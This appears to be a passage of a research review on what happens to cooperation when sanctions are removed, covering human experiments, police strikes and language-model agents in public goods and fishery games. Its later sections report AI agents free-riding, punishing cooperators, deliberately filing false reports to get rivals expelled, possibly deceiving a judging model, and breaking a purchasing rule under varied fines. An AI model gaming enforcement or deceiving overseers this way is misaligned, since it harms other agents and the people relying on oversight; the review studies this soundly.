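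When the fine was removed, contributions in the fined groups fell from 14.1 points to 7.7. In the groups that never had a fine, they fell from 8.5 to 5.7. The groups that lost the fine still contributed somewhat more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mizuno and Shimizu had predicted the opposite. They point out that their comparison groups contributed only 28% of what they had, compared with 50% in the experiment by Chen, Pillutla and Yao. Damage to cooperation may be hard to detect when cooperation is already that low.

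### A fine that ended and lateness that stayed

The most famous result on removing a sanction comes from a field experiment. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private daycare centers in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents came late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, they introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centers. A parent more than ten minutes late paid 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, at a time when the monthly fee was about $380. Twelve weeks later, the centers cancelled the fine with a bulletin board notice that gave no explanation.

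The table shows late arrivals per center per week, averaged from their data.

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The attendance records fit two explanations. Gneezy and Rustichini prefer the one in which the fine gave parents information. The contract stated a closing time but no penalty for missing it, so a parent who was late too often might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and parents still knew this after the center withdrew it. The other explanation, suggested by the paper's title, is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher and now felt that they were buying a service.

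In this case, the institution, a fine, caused the misbehavior, and removing it did not undo the damage. There was no statistically significant difference between the parents' behavior in the weeks before the fine ended and in the weeks after. A tribunal that fines agents much less than they gain from theft might do similar harm if the agents had previously avoided stealing because they didn't know what the penalty would be.

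The study provides limited evidence about removal because all six centers dropped the fine in the same week, leaving none that kept it for comparison, and the counting stopped four weeks later. The parents might have returned to their old habits by the end of the year. The effect also seems to depend on circumstances. When researchers later described the daycare problem to online respondents, a fine made them less willing to be late, and their willingness returned to its starting level once the fine was removed. Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behavior, but the conflicting results are a reason not to expect every small fine to backfire.

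### Habits that outlast the institution

Other experiments found that good behavior learned under good institutions persists after those institutions are gone. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) first had people play dozens of rounds of a two-person game in which each could cooperate or defect. The chance of another round with the same partner was 7 in 8 in one environment and 1 in 8 in the other, where defecting against a cooperative partner also paid more. Cooperation can last only if that chance is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, and P the payoff for mutual defection. This threshold was 0.25 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, so cooperation could last only in the first. Players learned to cooperate in the first environment and to defect in the second.

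Everyone then played one-time anonymous games in which players gained nothing by being generous. In the simplest, a player divides 100 units of money with a stranger who has no say. People from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7 on average, and people from the other environment gave 9.5. In an online version with 237 Americans, the figures were 27.4 and 16.5. The recipients in that version had taken no part in the earlier games, so nobody could have been repaying them for past kindness. In a second laboratory experiment, people from the cooperative environment were also more willing to pay to punish a stranger's selfishness.

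The effect appeared mainly in people who relied on intuition. Peysakhovich and Rand identified them using three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Among people who solved all three, the earlier environment made no significant difference. This fits the idea that the carried-over generosity is a habit that people can override if they stop to think.

Everyone went through one environment or the other, so the experiment can't separate the good done by the cooperative rules from the harm done by the others. It also had no fines or judges to enforce cooperation, relying instead on people's expectation of meeting again.

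*Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs* (Engl, Riedl and Weber, 2021) tested a real penalty against a proper baseline. Its 272 participants played two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds. In some sessions, a central authority watched one game and took all of a player's income from that game if they contributed less than the required minimum. It had no power over the other game.

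When the authority required full contributions, players complied 99.6% of the time. Contributions to the unwatched game were also 3.4 tokens higher than in sessions with no authority, about 30% of the 11.1-token increase in the watched game. Afterward, everyone played a single round with no authority. Players who had previously played under an authority contributed more than those who hadn't, both with their old partners and with strangers. They also expected others to contribute more and were more willing to match what others gave.

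Roberto Galbiati, Emeric Henry and Nicolas Jacquemet reported a similar carry-over in *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation* (2018). Players met in pairs for several rounds and then changed partners, with fines for defecting in randomly chosen pairings. Past fines raised cooperation in later pairings that had none, partly because earlier partners had behaved well under the fine, and people who have met good partners tend to treat the next one better. Since the fines came and went throughout, the experiment shows how a recent fine affects the next encounter but provides little evidence about a society that has lost its fines for good.

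### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. When a sanction is removed, cooperation nearly always falls below its level under the sanction. Engl and colleagues instead compared people who had lost an institution with people who had never had one. In Mizuno and Shimizu's data, contributions fell by almost half after the fine was removed, but ended no lower than in groups that had never had a fine. Only a few studies, such as the one by Chen, Pillutla and Yao, found that people who had lost a sanction cooperated less than people who had never had one.

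A real difference remains, and it probably depends on what people can learn about each other while the sanction is in force. Suppose half of a population cooperates out of conviction and the other half only when it pays. Without a fine, anyone who cooperates must have conviction. If a fine deters every selfish person, everyone cooperates, and a cooperative partner is only 50% likely to have conviction. If a weaker fine deters half of the selfish people, 75% of the population cooperates, and a cooperative partner is about 67% likely to have conviction. Someone who needs to be 60% sure that a partner has conviction would keep cooperating after the weaker fine ended, but not after the stronger one did.

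In *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law*, Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet found that meeting a cooperative partner when no fine was in force raised a player's later cooperation about twice as much as meeting one under a fine. In the earliest pairings, when players knew least about one another, having already played under a fine lowered cooperation.

The same reasoning may explain the results of Engl and colleagues. Their players could watch each other in the unregulated game throughout, so they could see who gave freely. Peysakhovich and Rand's players had no outside authority to credit for a partner's cooperation. In an earlier experiment by Mizuno and Shimizu, players also saw others cooperate for five rounds before punishment began, and removing it did no measurable harm.

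People can also learn something from the fact that a sanction was introduced. *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems* (van der Weele, 2007) models a government that knows better than its citizens how many of them are selfish. Citizens infer from a heavy sanction that many are, which destroys trust, so the government may prefer a light one. Participants in a laboratory experiment can't infer this from a fine that was assigned at random.

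How people interpret the removal also matters. *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions* (Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues, 2025) reports public goods experiments with 2,823 Americans online. Everyone played one round under a sanction and one after it ended. Some participants read that the researchers were removing the sanction because "We trust that most people invest sufficiently." Others read that the researchers did not trust them, or received no reason.

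People contributed 25% more on average when the removal of punishment came with a message of trust than when it came with no explanation. This held whether a central authority, an outsider or a fellow player had done the punishing. Contributions were about as low with no explanation as with a message of distrust. In a longer version of the experiment, groups that lost punishment but received the message of trust contributed about as much as groups that still had punishment. When the latter groups lost punishment a round later, without explanation, they contributed less than the groups that had received the message.

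The message changed nobody's payoff, so it must have worked through expectations or a sense of obligation, which is close to Basu's account of how laws work. An operator who shuts down a tribunal could affect what follows by how they word the announcement. But players in Posten and colleagues' study learned nothing about their earnings until the end, so they could not detect free-riding that contradicted the message. The study also had no groups that had never been under a sanction. It is unknown whether a reassuring message would still work after a visible theft.

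The length of the test may also matter. Engl and colleagues measured only one round after the removal. Even while the authority was still watching the other game, contributions to the unwatched game fell from a peak of 14.5 tokens to 6.9 by the last round. A habit visible in the first round after a removal may not last through twenty rounds with free-riders.

Language-model agents that know they all run the same model may lose less trust than people do when a fine ends. They have some evidence about each other's dispositions that doesn't depend on seeing how anyone behaved under the fine.

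### Choosing punishment, and misusing it

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided when punishment was available. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let the participants decide. Before each of 30 rounds, 84 people chose between a community where members could punish and reward each other and one where they couldn't. About two thirds started in the community without sanctions. Contributions there fell toward zero, and by the end more than nine in ten participants had joined the one with sanctions, where nearly everyone contributed almost everything.

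Most people who moved changed their behavior within a round or two, giving more after joining the community with sanctions and less after leaving it. They seem to have been responding to the rules and to what others were doing, since the same person behaved differently in each place. But people chose when to move, so those who left may have already been planning to free-ride. The experiment also shows that a community without sanctions can empty out while people are free to move to one that has them. A town that closes its only tribunal is different because its residents have no such alternative. Researchers have since given language models the same choice between communities.

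People can also use the power to punish against those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same public goods experiment in 16 cities, with 1,120 participants (*Antisocial punishment across societies*, 2008). In places such as Boston and Copenhagen, people punished almost only free-riders. In others, such as Athens and Muscat, they also spent heavily on punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 6 to about 18 tokens out of 20. Where many people punished cooperators, the option to punish did little to raise contributions.

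Punishment of cooperators was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. The participants were mostly students, and the correlation doesn't show that weak law causes people to punish cooperators. The comparison does show that the same formal rules can support cooperation in one population and fail to do so in another. A group that misuses punishment might be no worse off without it.

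*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) investigated when punishment leaves a group better off. Most studies vary one feature of the game at a time, but this one varied 14 at once, including group size, the number of rounds, the cost of punishing and whether players could talk. Its 7,100 participants played under 360 sets of conditions, paired so that the two in each pair differed only in whether players could punish.

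Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but it made groups poorer on average because both the punisher and the target lose money. In the first wave of experiments, earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything. The effect on earnings varied widely by setting, from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%. The researchers had run each game only once, so they calculated these extremes by grouping similar games. In a second, preregistered wave, with 8 to 12 runs of every game, the effects ranged from a gain of 29% to a loss of 44%.

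Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of punishment's effect, but most features of the game had effects that depended on other features. For instance, the benefit of a longer game depended on whether the group could talk. No players in these experiments lost the power to punish partway through, but the results still matter for interpreting experiments that remove it. Contributions can fall after the removal while the group's total earnings rise, which would look like a collapse in a study that reports only contributions.

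### Cities without police

In laboratory experiments, sanctions involve small sums and the participants go home after an hour or two. A few cities have lost their police for hours, weeks or months, and these cases are the closest parallels in human history to the town that loses its tribunal.

On September 19, 1944, German occupation forces arrested much of the Danish police and deported about two thousand officers to concentration camps. An unarmed watch corps patrolled Copenhagen until the liberation in May 1945. The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes later publicized the crime figures. Robberies in the city rose from about ten a month in 1943 to around a hundred a month after the arrests. Thefts reported to insurers rose roughly tenfold. Fraud and embezzlement, where the victim usually knows who did it, barely increased. Courts gave convicted thieves harsher sentences, with no obvious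 effect.

This is good evidence that the loss of enforcement caused crime. The Germans arrested the police because they feared the force would side with the resistance, not in response to a crime wave. The difference between robbery and fraud also fits Becker's model, since the chance of being identified fell far more for robbers than for embezzlers. But the last winter of the occupation also brought shortages, weapons and political violence. No comparable city kept its police, so nobody can separate the effects of these conditions from the effect of the arrests.

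The Montreal police strike of October 7, 1969, lasted about 16 hours. Robbers held up at least six banks, crowds looted around a hundred shops, and two people died. The speed of the disorder suggests that only the police had kept some people from committing crimes. But firefighters had also walked out, and taxi drivers used the day to attack the garage of a limousine company they had long been in dispute with. Broken windows may also have encouraged others to join in, an effect that experimenters have studied with litter and graffiti. The strike is therefore evidence of how fast disorder can spread on one exceptional day, but it is weak evidence of how people would have behaved if the strike had lasted for weeks.

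A more systematic study, Erdwin Pfuhl's *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (1983), examined strikes in eleven American cities during the 1970s and found no consistent rise in reported burglary, robbery or theft. But the police themselves record most crimes, so a strike could increase crime while reducing how much of it is recorded. Supervisors and officers from other forces also often kept up some patrols, so the chance of arrest fell but not to zero.

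Killings are harder to miss than other crimes. When the military police of the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo stopped patrolling in February 2017, the union of the civil police, a separate force, counted more than 100 killings in about a week, several times the usual rate. The count was unofficial, but journalists also reported full morgues, and the federal government sent in the army. The outcome was much worse than in the American cities, perhaps because Brazil was already more violent before the strike. If so, the damage from losing enforcement depends on how many people were ready to offend, which can't be inferred from a low crime rate while the police are working.

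Courts, employers and families remained in all these cases, and during the strikes people could expect the police to return. These cases show the effect of losing one part of an institution, usually for a short time.

### Honesty where institutions are weak

Slow decay is harder to observe than a strike, so *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies* (Gächter and Schulz, 2016) compared countries. It ranked 23 countries by the extent of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in 2003. Years later, 2,568 young people in those countries rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of one to five paid that many units of money, and a six paid nothing. Nobody could tell who lied, so the task measures something close to how far people have internalized the rules.

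If everyone had told the truth, the average claim would have been 2.5, and if everyone had lied as much as possible, it would have been 5. The actual averages were about 3.2 in countries with fewer violations and about 3.5 in countries with more. Few people anywhere claimed the maximum regardless of what they rolled. Many seem to have bent the rules in a way they could justify to themselves, for example by rolling twice and reporting the better result. If everyone had done that, the average would have been 3.47.

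The participants were too young in 2003 to have caused their countries' corruption, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. But poverty or inherited culture could have produced both the corruption and the dishonesty. Peysakhovich and Rand assigned participants at random, which makes it more plausible that institutions shape private conduct, but their experiment lasted less than a day, while Gächter and Schulz measured the results of a whole upbringing. The difference between countries was also small compared with how much honesty remained in all of them when no one was watching. Since each country was measured only once, the data can't show whether people become less honest when a good institution decays, or how long that would take.

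## Games in which language-model agents can punish free-riders

In games where people contribute to a common project, they usually contribute more when they can punish free-riders, and less once they lose that power. Researchers have put language models into similar games to see whether agents will pay to punish each other and whether punishment makes them cooperate.

### A fishery with no enforcement

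The best-known game in which language models share a resource has no sanctions. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced this game, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). In its fishery scenario, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch. The simulator then reveals all the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently. The agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, and they succeed if the lake lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a shared river. Agents can complain about a large catch, but they can't fine anyone or ban them from the lake.

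Most models of that time failed to keep the resource going all year. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each scenario. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of its 15 runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never succeeded, and they usually exhausted the resource in the first month, before the agents could talk.

Many of these failures look like miscalculation. When the experimenters added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. In a separate test, models chose a harvest with no group to talk to. How often a model chose a sustainable harvest in this test explained 92% of the variation between models in how long the resource lasted in the group game. An agent that ruins a lake because it can't work out what its harvest will do hasn't necessarily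 chosen to free-ride, so these collapses are weak evidence of how agents behave when they understand the consequences of their actions.

Conversation partly substituted for an institution. In most discussions, the agents agreed on a limit that the resource could sustain. When the experimenters prevented the four best models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined, instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The resource then lasted all year in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 in the original setup. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large share in its first month and cut back after the others objected. The difference between the setups is small, but it suggests that one agent that doesn't care about an agreement can undermine it when there is no penalty for breaking it.

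Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) later reran the fishery in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and got better results. With GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, it lasted the full year in every run, while with smaller models it collapsed within about two months. In a mixed group, one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first but reduced its catch when the others proposed a limit, and the fishery survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, it survived in one run out of three. With three, it collapsed in the first month, before the others could persuade them to fish less.

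The same models could behave differently when the story changed. Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a mathematically equivalent game in which agents shared a house and had to clear away trash. Eight of the models that had ruined the fishery also played this version, and five of them kept the house livable all year. The newest model in these runs, DeepSeek-V3, came out at the end of 2024. Current models reason much better and would probably ruin the fishery by mistake less often, but better reasoning might also help an agent see when it can gain by free-riding.

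### A choice between two institutions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility with a public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Language models chose between a community with sanctions and one without, as people had in an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach.

Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a sanctioning institution or a sanction-free one. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its institution's project. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among that institution's members. Every agent had another 20 tokens for the second stage. Members of the sanctioning institution could spend these on each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. A token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and a token spent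 on punishment took away 3. Agents kept whatever they didn't spend.

Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes. But in a group of seven, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so an agent earns about 15.4 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by contributing them. Six punishment tokens are enough to cancel this gain. The other six members could therefore deter a free-rider by spending one token each, if the free-rider expected all of them to do it, but every member would still prefer to leave the spending to the others.

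The agents could not talk to each other and got new identity numbers every round, so they could punish an agent for what it had just done but could not track who free-rode across rounds. They saw their own last five rounds and anonymous data about everyone else. The prompts explained the rules but did not give them a goal.

In the table, a choice counts as free-riding if the agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last column is calculated from the published averages. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without punishment, an average contribution of c would give average earnings of 40 + 0.6c, so any shortfall is the average loss from punishment.

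| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning institution | Free-riding | Tokens lost to punishment, per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 5.2 |
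| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 3.4 |

The first four are conventional models, and the rest are OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The conventional models never free-rode. Llama contributed about as much as the people in the original experiment, who averaged 18.3. But the people punished more than they rewarded, and every language model did the opposite. GPT-4o agents almost never punished and earned the most of any group, 48.1 tokens a round. The o3-mini agents at high effort earned 37.0, less than they would have earned by neither contributing nor punishing. A group can contribute a lot and still earn little because of what it spends on punishment, as Alsobay and colleagues also found with people.

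### Why reasoning models free-rode

Each agent had to explain its decisions, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations into categories. Among models whose cooperation grew over time, 91.5% of the explanations for contribution decisions appealed to cooperation, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini, whose contributions fell to zero. o1-mini justified 28.3% of its contribution decisions by free-riding and 35.9% by game-theoretic self-interest. In one explanation, it noted that the sanction-free institution could not enforce cooperation and concluded that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff."

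When choosing an institution, o1-mini cited risk in 36.7% of its explanations and complexity in 27.3%, compared with 5.8% and 0.4% for the cooperative models. It tended to avoid the sanctioning institution, which might have restrained it, and then free-rode because nothing else restrained it. That institution was open and working throughout, so it failed through disuse. A town's tribunal could fail in the same way if residents could opt out of its authority.

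Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that training models to reason can lead them to choices that make sense for each agent but hurt the group. The agents' stated reasons support this, although they may not be what drove the choices. The comparison between models is weaker evidence, because o1-mini and Llama differ in much more than how long they reason. The three versions of o3-mini are a cleaner test because they differ only in reasoning effort. Their average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6. The low and medium versions mostly contributed about half their tokens every round, whatever happened. The high-effort version was less predictable, swinging between contributing heavily and free-riding. These results are uncertain, because the high-effort version played only one game, as did o1-preview, while the other models played five.

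The contrast between Llama and o1-mini survived several changes to the game. With a multiplier of 2.5, which makes contributing more worthwhile for everyone, o1-mini free-rode even more, in 90.5% of its choices. When the prompt described a community project instead of an abstract game, its free-riding fell to 45.7%, and Llama still never free-rode. When a punishment token took away only 1 token instead of 3, Llama contributed 18.8 tokens, almost the same as before. If Llama had been contributing to avoid punishment, its contributions should have dropped at least a little. Each variation was run as a single game, but the results suggest that Llama's cooperation came mostly from its training.

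The conventional models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* may also have cooperated partly because their prompt did not tell them to pursue their own gain, so they were free to treat the group's success as the goal. In CoopEval, models told to pursue their own gain defected throughout when no institution changed the payoffs.

### Punishment without a gain in cooperation

Because agents in that experiment chose their institution, the results don't establish whether sanctions made them contribute. The more cooperative models may simply have preferred the institution with sanctions. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared the effects more directly by running the same models with and without punishment.

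Level-k theory classifies players by how many steps of reasoning they take about each other. In the standard test, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player expects the others to average 50 and picks 33, and a level-2 player expects 33 and picks 22. Teo used this theory to study Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

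Teo's public goods game follows the one that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran with people. Four agents play ten rounds with 20 tokens each. In the version with punishment, an agent sees what the others contributed and can pay 1 token to take 3 from any of them. The table shows average contributions in the last round. The final column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means more generous agents received more punishment.

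| Model size (billion parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment did not raise contributions at any size. In comparable experiments with people, it raised them by about 12 tokens in the last round. One reason for the difference is that, without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the human data that Teo used, while the models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose, so there was no decline for punishment to prevent.

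The agents also seem to have learned little from one round to the next. When the prompt stated what the others would give, the largest model matched their contributions about as closely as people do, but it did not adjust in the same way during repeated play. It also kept contributing in the last round at nearly every setting, even when the prompt announced that the game was about to end. A past fine can't deter an agent that doesn't adjust to what happened in earlier rounds.

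At three of the six model sizes, agents also punished high contributors rather than low ones. Revenge doesn't seem to explain this, since Teo found almost no correlation between receiving punishment in one round and handing it out in the next. In the models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, the pattern appeared in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Teo interprets this as the models punishing whoever stands out most. The largest model punished low contributors, but it still did not gain from being able to punish.

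Teo treats the agents' choice of whom to punish as a secondary finding because it varied with model size and prompt wording. The software also counted any answer it couldn't interpret as zero punishment, so the agents probably punished more than the data show. A more serious limitation is that the study used Qwen 2.5, which dates from 2024, and even the 32-billion-parameter version is far weaker than the models people now use as agents. Teo notes that larger models in another study did stop cooperating in the last round of a finite game. Such models look further ahead and might respond more to the threat of punishment.

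### Switching punishment off

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) removed punishment partway through some runs of a simulation, but the agents were simple programs, not language models. Ten agents fished from a lake and could punish anyone who exceeded the group's limit. From time to time, an agent compared its earnings with another's and, if the other was earning more, usually copied its fishing effort and its views about the proper limit. In the runs where the researchers switched punishment off at step 15, cooperation then collapsed, and the fish ran out sooner than in runs that kept punishment.

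This removal experiment has a proper comparison and shows collapse causing misbehavior, but the result follows largely from how the researchers programmed the agents. Once nobody pays penalties, agents that overfish earn more, and the others copy them. The test confirms that the simulated economy behaves as theory predicts, but it doesn't show whether a language model would imitate a successful overfisher.

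The language-model runs used a similar lake, and agents could punish others throughout. Each agent had to eat a fixed amount of fish every round or starve. Unlike GovSim's prompts, these did not explain how the fish stock grew or how catches depended on effort, so the agents had to infer this from what happened to them and to others. After each round, they proposed community rules and voted on which to adopt. A run ended when the fish ran out, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

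How long a community survived depended heavily on the model. When fish reproduced quickly, communities running DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while those running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds. The agents began with either generous maxims, such as leaving fish for future generations, or selfish ones, such as taking as much as possible before others did. Generous maxims helped the larger models when fish were scarce. When fish were plentiful, the same maxims sometimes led agents running smaller models to catch too little and starve, so a short survival time is not always a sign of misbehavior.

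DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so its success complicates the conclusion of *Corrupted by Reasoning*. But the two games create different incentives. Self-interest favors free-riding in any single round of a public goods game, while in Gupta and colleagues' fishery, an agent that helps ruin the lake may starve, so it has some reason to hold back.

To find out what made communities last, Gupta and colleagues ran three of the models without the vote on a common rule, without information about how others were doing, or without either. Communities lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither, 17.6 with only the information, and 27.1 with only the vote. The information may have helped so little because agents imitated whoever had recently caught the most. A publicly agreed rule seems to have helped, but agents in all of these communities could punish each other, so the experiment can't show whether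 the rule would have held without penalties.

### Removing agents that others report

An institution can also expel violators instead of fining them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested a system in which agents report each other and a central mechanism removes offenders. A removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the run.

The researchers built three environments. In one, marketing agents compete for the votes of simulated social media users. In another, chatbots compete to give the answer that users prefer. The third is a fishery based on GovSim. Each environment has written rules adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. Half the agents in each population were compliant and half were not. Some of the noncompliant agents were models that the researchers had trained on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments.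 Others had prompts telling them to win at all costs, in some cases with hints or direct instructions to abuse the reporting system.

At first, the mechanism removed any agent that was reported. The bad agents broke the rules more often, as expected. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the specially trained agents also filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. The mechanism ended up removing compliant agents almost as fast as violators. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to get rid of rivals.

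In the fishery, the same agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A marketing agent benefits from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, while a fishing agent benefits most from the removal of those that overfish. Prompted agents were less selective. When they were told simply to win aggressively, false reports eliminated so many agents that fishery runs ended within three rounds, before overfishing could end them.

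The basic mechanism never investigates the agent that makes a report. Violators can therefore report others without the fear of exposure that keeps them silent in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, but agents can also make false reports without risk.

Ye and Steinhardt compared this mechanism with four alternatives:

- **Checked** has a small language model review the target's recent actions and removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation.
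- **Backfire** also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report.
- **RepVote** gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports and checks a target only when the reputations of those reporting it add up to a threshold.
- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote but imposes a penalty for false reports that grows each time.

In EscRepVote, an agent with v valid reports and f false ones has the reputation

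(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how much a false report counts. Everyone starts at 2/3, which is exactly the threshold, so one report from a new agent triggers a check. With k = 3, a first false report cuts the reporter's reputation to 1/3 and a second cuts it to 1/6. Its next report then has little effect unless other reports point to the same target. Under RepVote, the same two false reports would leave it at 2/5. An agent could also protect its standing under RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones, and the growing penalty is meant to prevent this.

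The next table shows how well each mechanism removes violators while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 means the mechanism does no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns are for the specially trained bad agents, and the last gives the lowest score across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 |
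|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire scored very well when bad agents were explicitly told to file false reports, since those reports soon got them removed. It did worse than chance among the chatbots in the table because it also expelled honest agents for occasional mistakes. EscRepVote was first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the safest choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect. However, it depends on a small model to judge the reports, and a clever violator might learn to deceive that model.

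These scores measure whom a mechanism removes, not how much it reduces violations. Expelling violators should reduce violations even if the threat of removal deters nobody. Ye and Steinhardt don't separate the effects of expulsion and deterrence, but the difference would matter if the mechanism were shut down. Agents it had deterred could start violating at once, whereas if it had worked by expulsion and the violators stayed out, little would change until new ones arrived.

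### Do sanctions sustain cooperation?

These experiments don't show that sanctions sustain cooperation among language-model agents. Only Teo's experiment compares the same models with and without punishment, and it found no benefit, though only in small models. Llama's contributions barely changed when punishment became weaker, and o1-mini mostly avoided the institution that could punish it. Differences between models were much larger than any effect of sanctions these studies can isolate.

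Sanctions may still be useful. Llama would have contributed without them, and Teo's agents hardly responded to what happened in earlier rounds, so neither is a good test of deterrence. A better test would use agents that tend to free-ride but can recognize when punishment would leave them worse off than contributing. Reasoning models such as o1-mini seem to fit that description, but none of these experiments required them to stay under an institution that could punish them.

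There is even less evidence on what happens when an institution is removed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents leave the sanctioning institution but never took it away from them. In GovSim's runs without conversation, the agents could never talk to each other, so they had no agreement to lose. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only for programmed agents.

The existing games could properly test the removal of punishment with little change. An experimenter could place all seven agents in the sanctioning institution for the first half of a game, then withdraw punishment in a random half of the groups, and run some groups that never had it. Llama would probably keep contributing. It would be more useful to test a model that contributes under punishment and free-rides without it, but these studies have not yet identified one.

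## Tests that vary the threat of punishment or the presence of an authority

The games described so far were poor tests of whether a threat of punishment keeps agents from misbehaving. A more direct test keeps the rule the same and varies its enforcement, such as the size of a fine, the presence of a police officer at an intersection or a note about an audit. Almost all of these tests hold enforcement at one level throughout a run, so they can show what enforcement adds to the effect of a rule, but not what agents do after enforcement is removed.

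### A small fine can reduce compliance

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) casts twelve language models as Penny, a purchasing assistant in a company's chat workspace. An employee asks Penny to choose one of five vendors for printer toner. A state environmental rule calls for a certified vendor on purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charges $5,200 and delivers in seven days, while the cheapest uncertified one charges $2,800 and delivers in two. Obeying the rule therefore adds $2,400 to the price and five days to the delivery time.

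The prompt presented the rule as a command, as a neutral statement that the state had enacted a regulation, or as something optional that might cost extra to ignore. It also either mentioned no fine or described one of three:

- a small fine of $2,400, with an audit unlikely
- a medium fine of $4,800, with an audit possible
- a large fine of $7,200, with an audit likely

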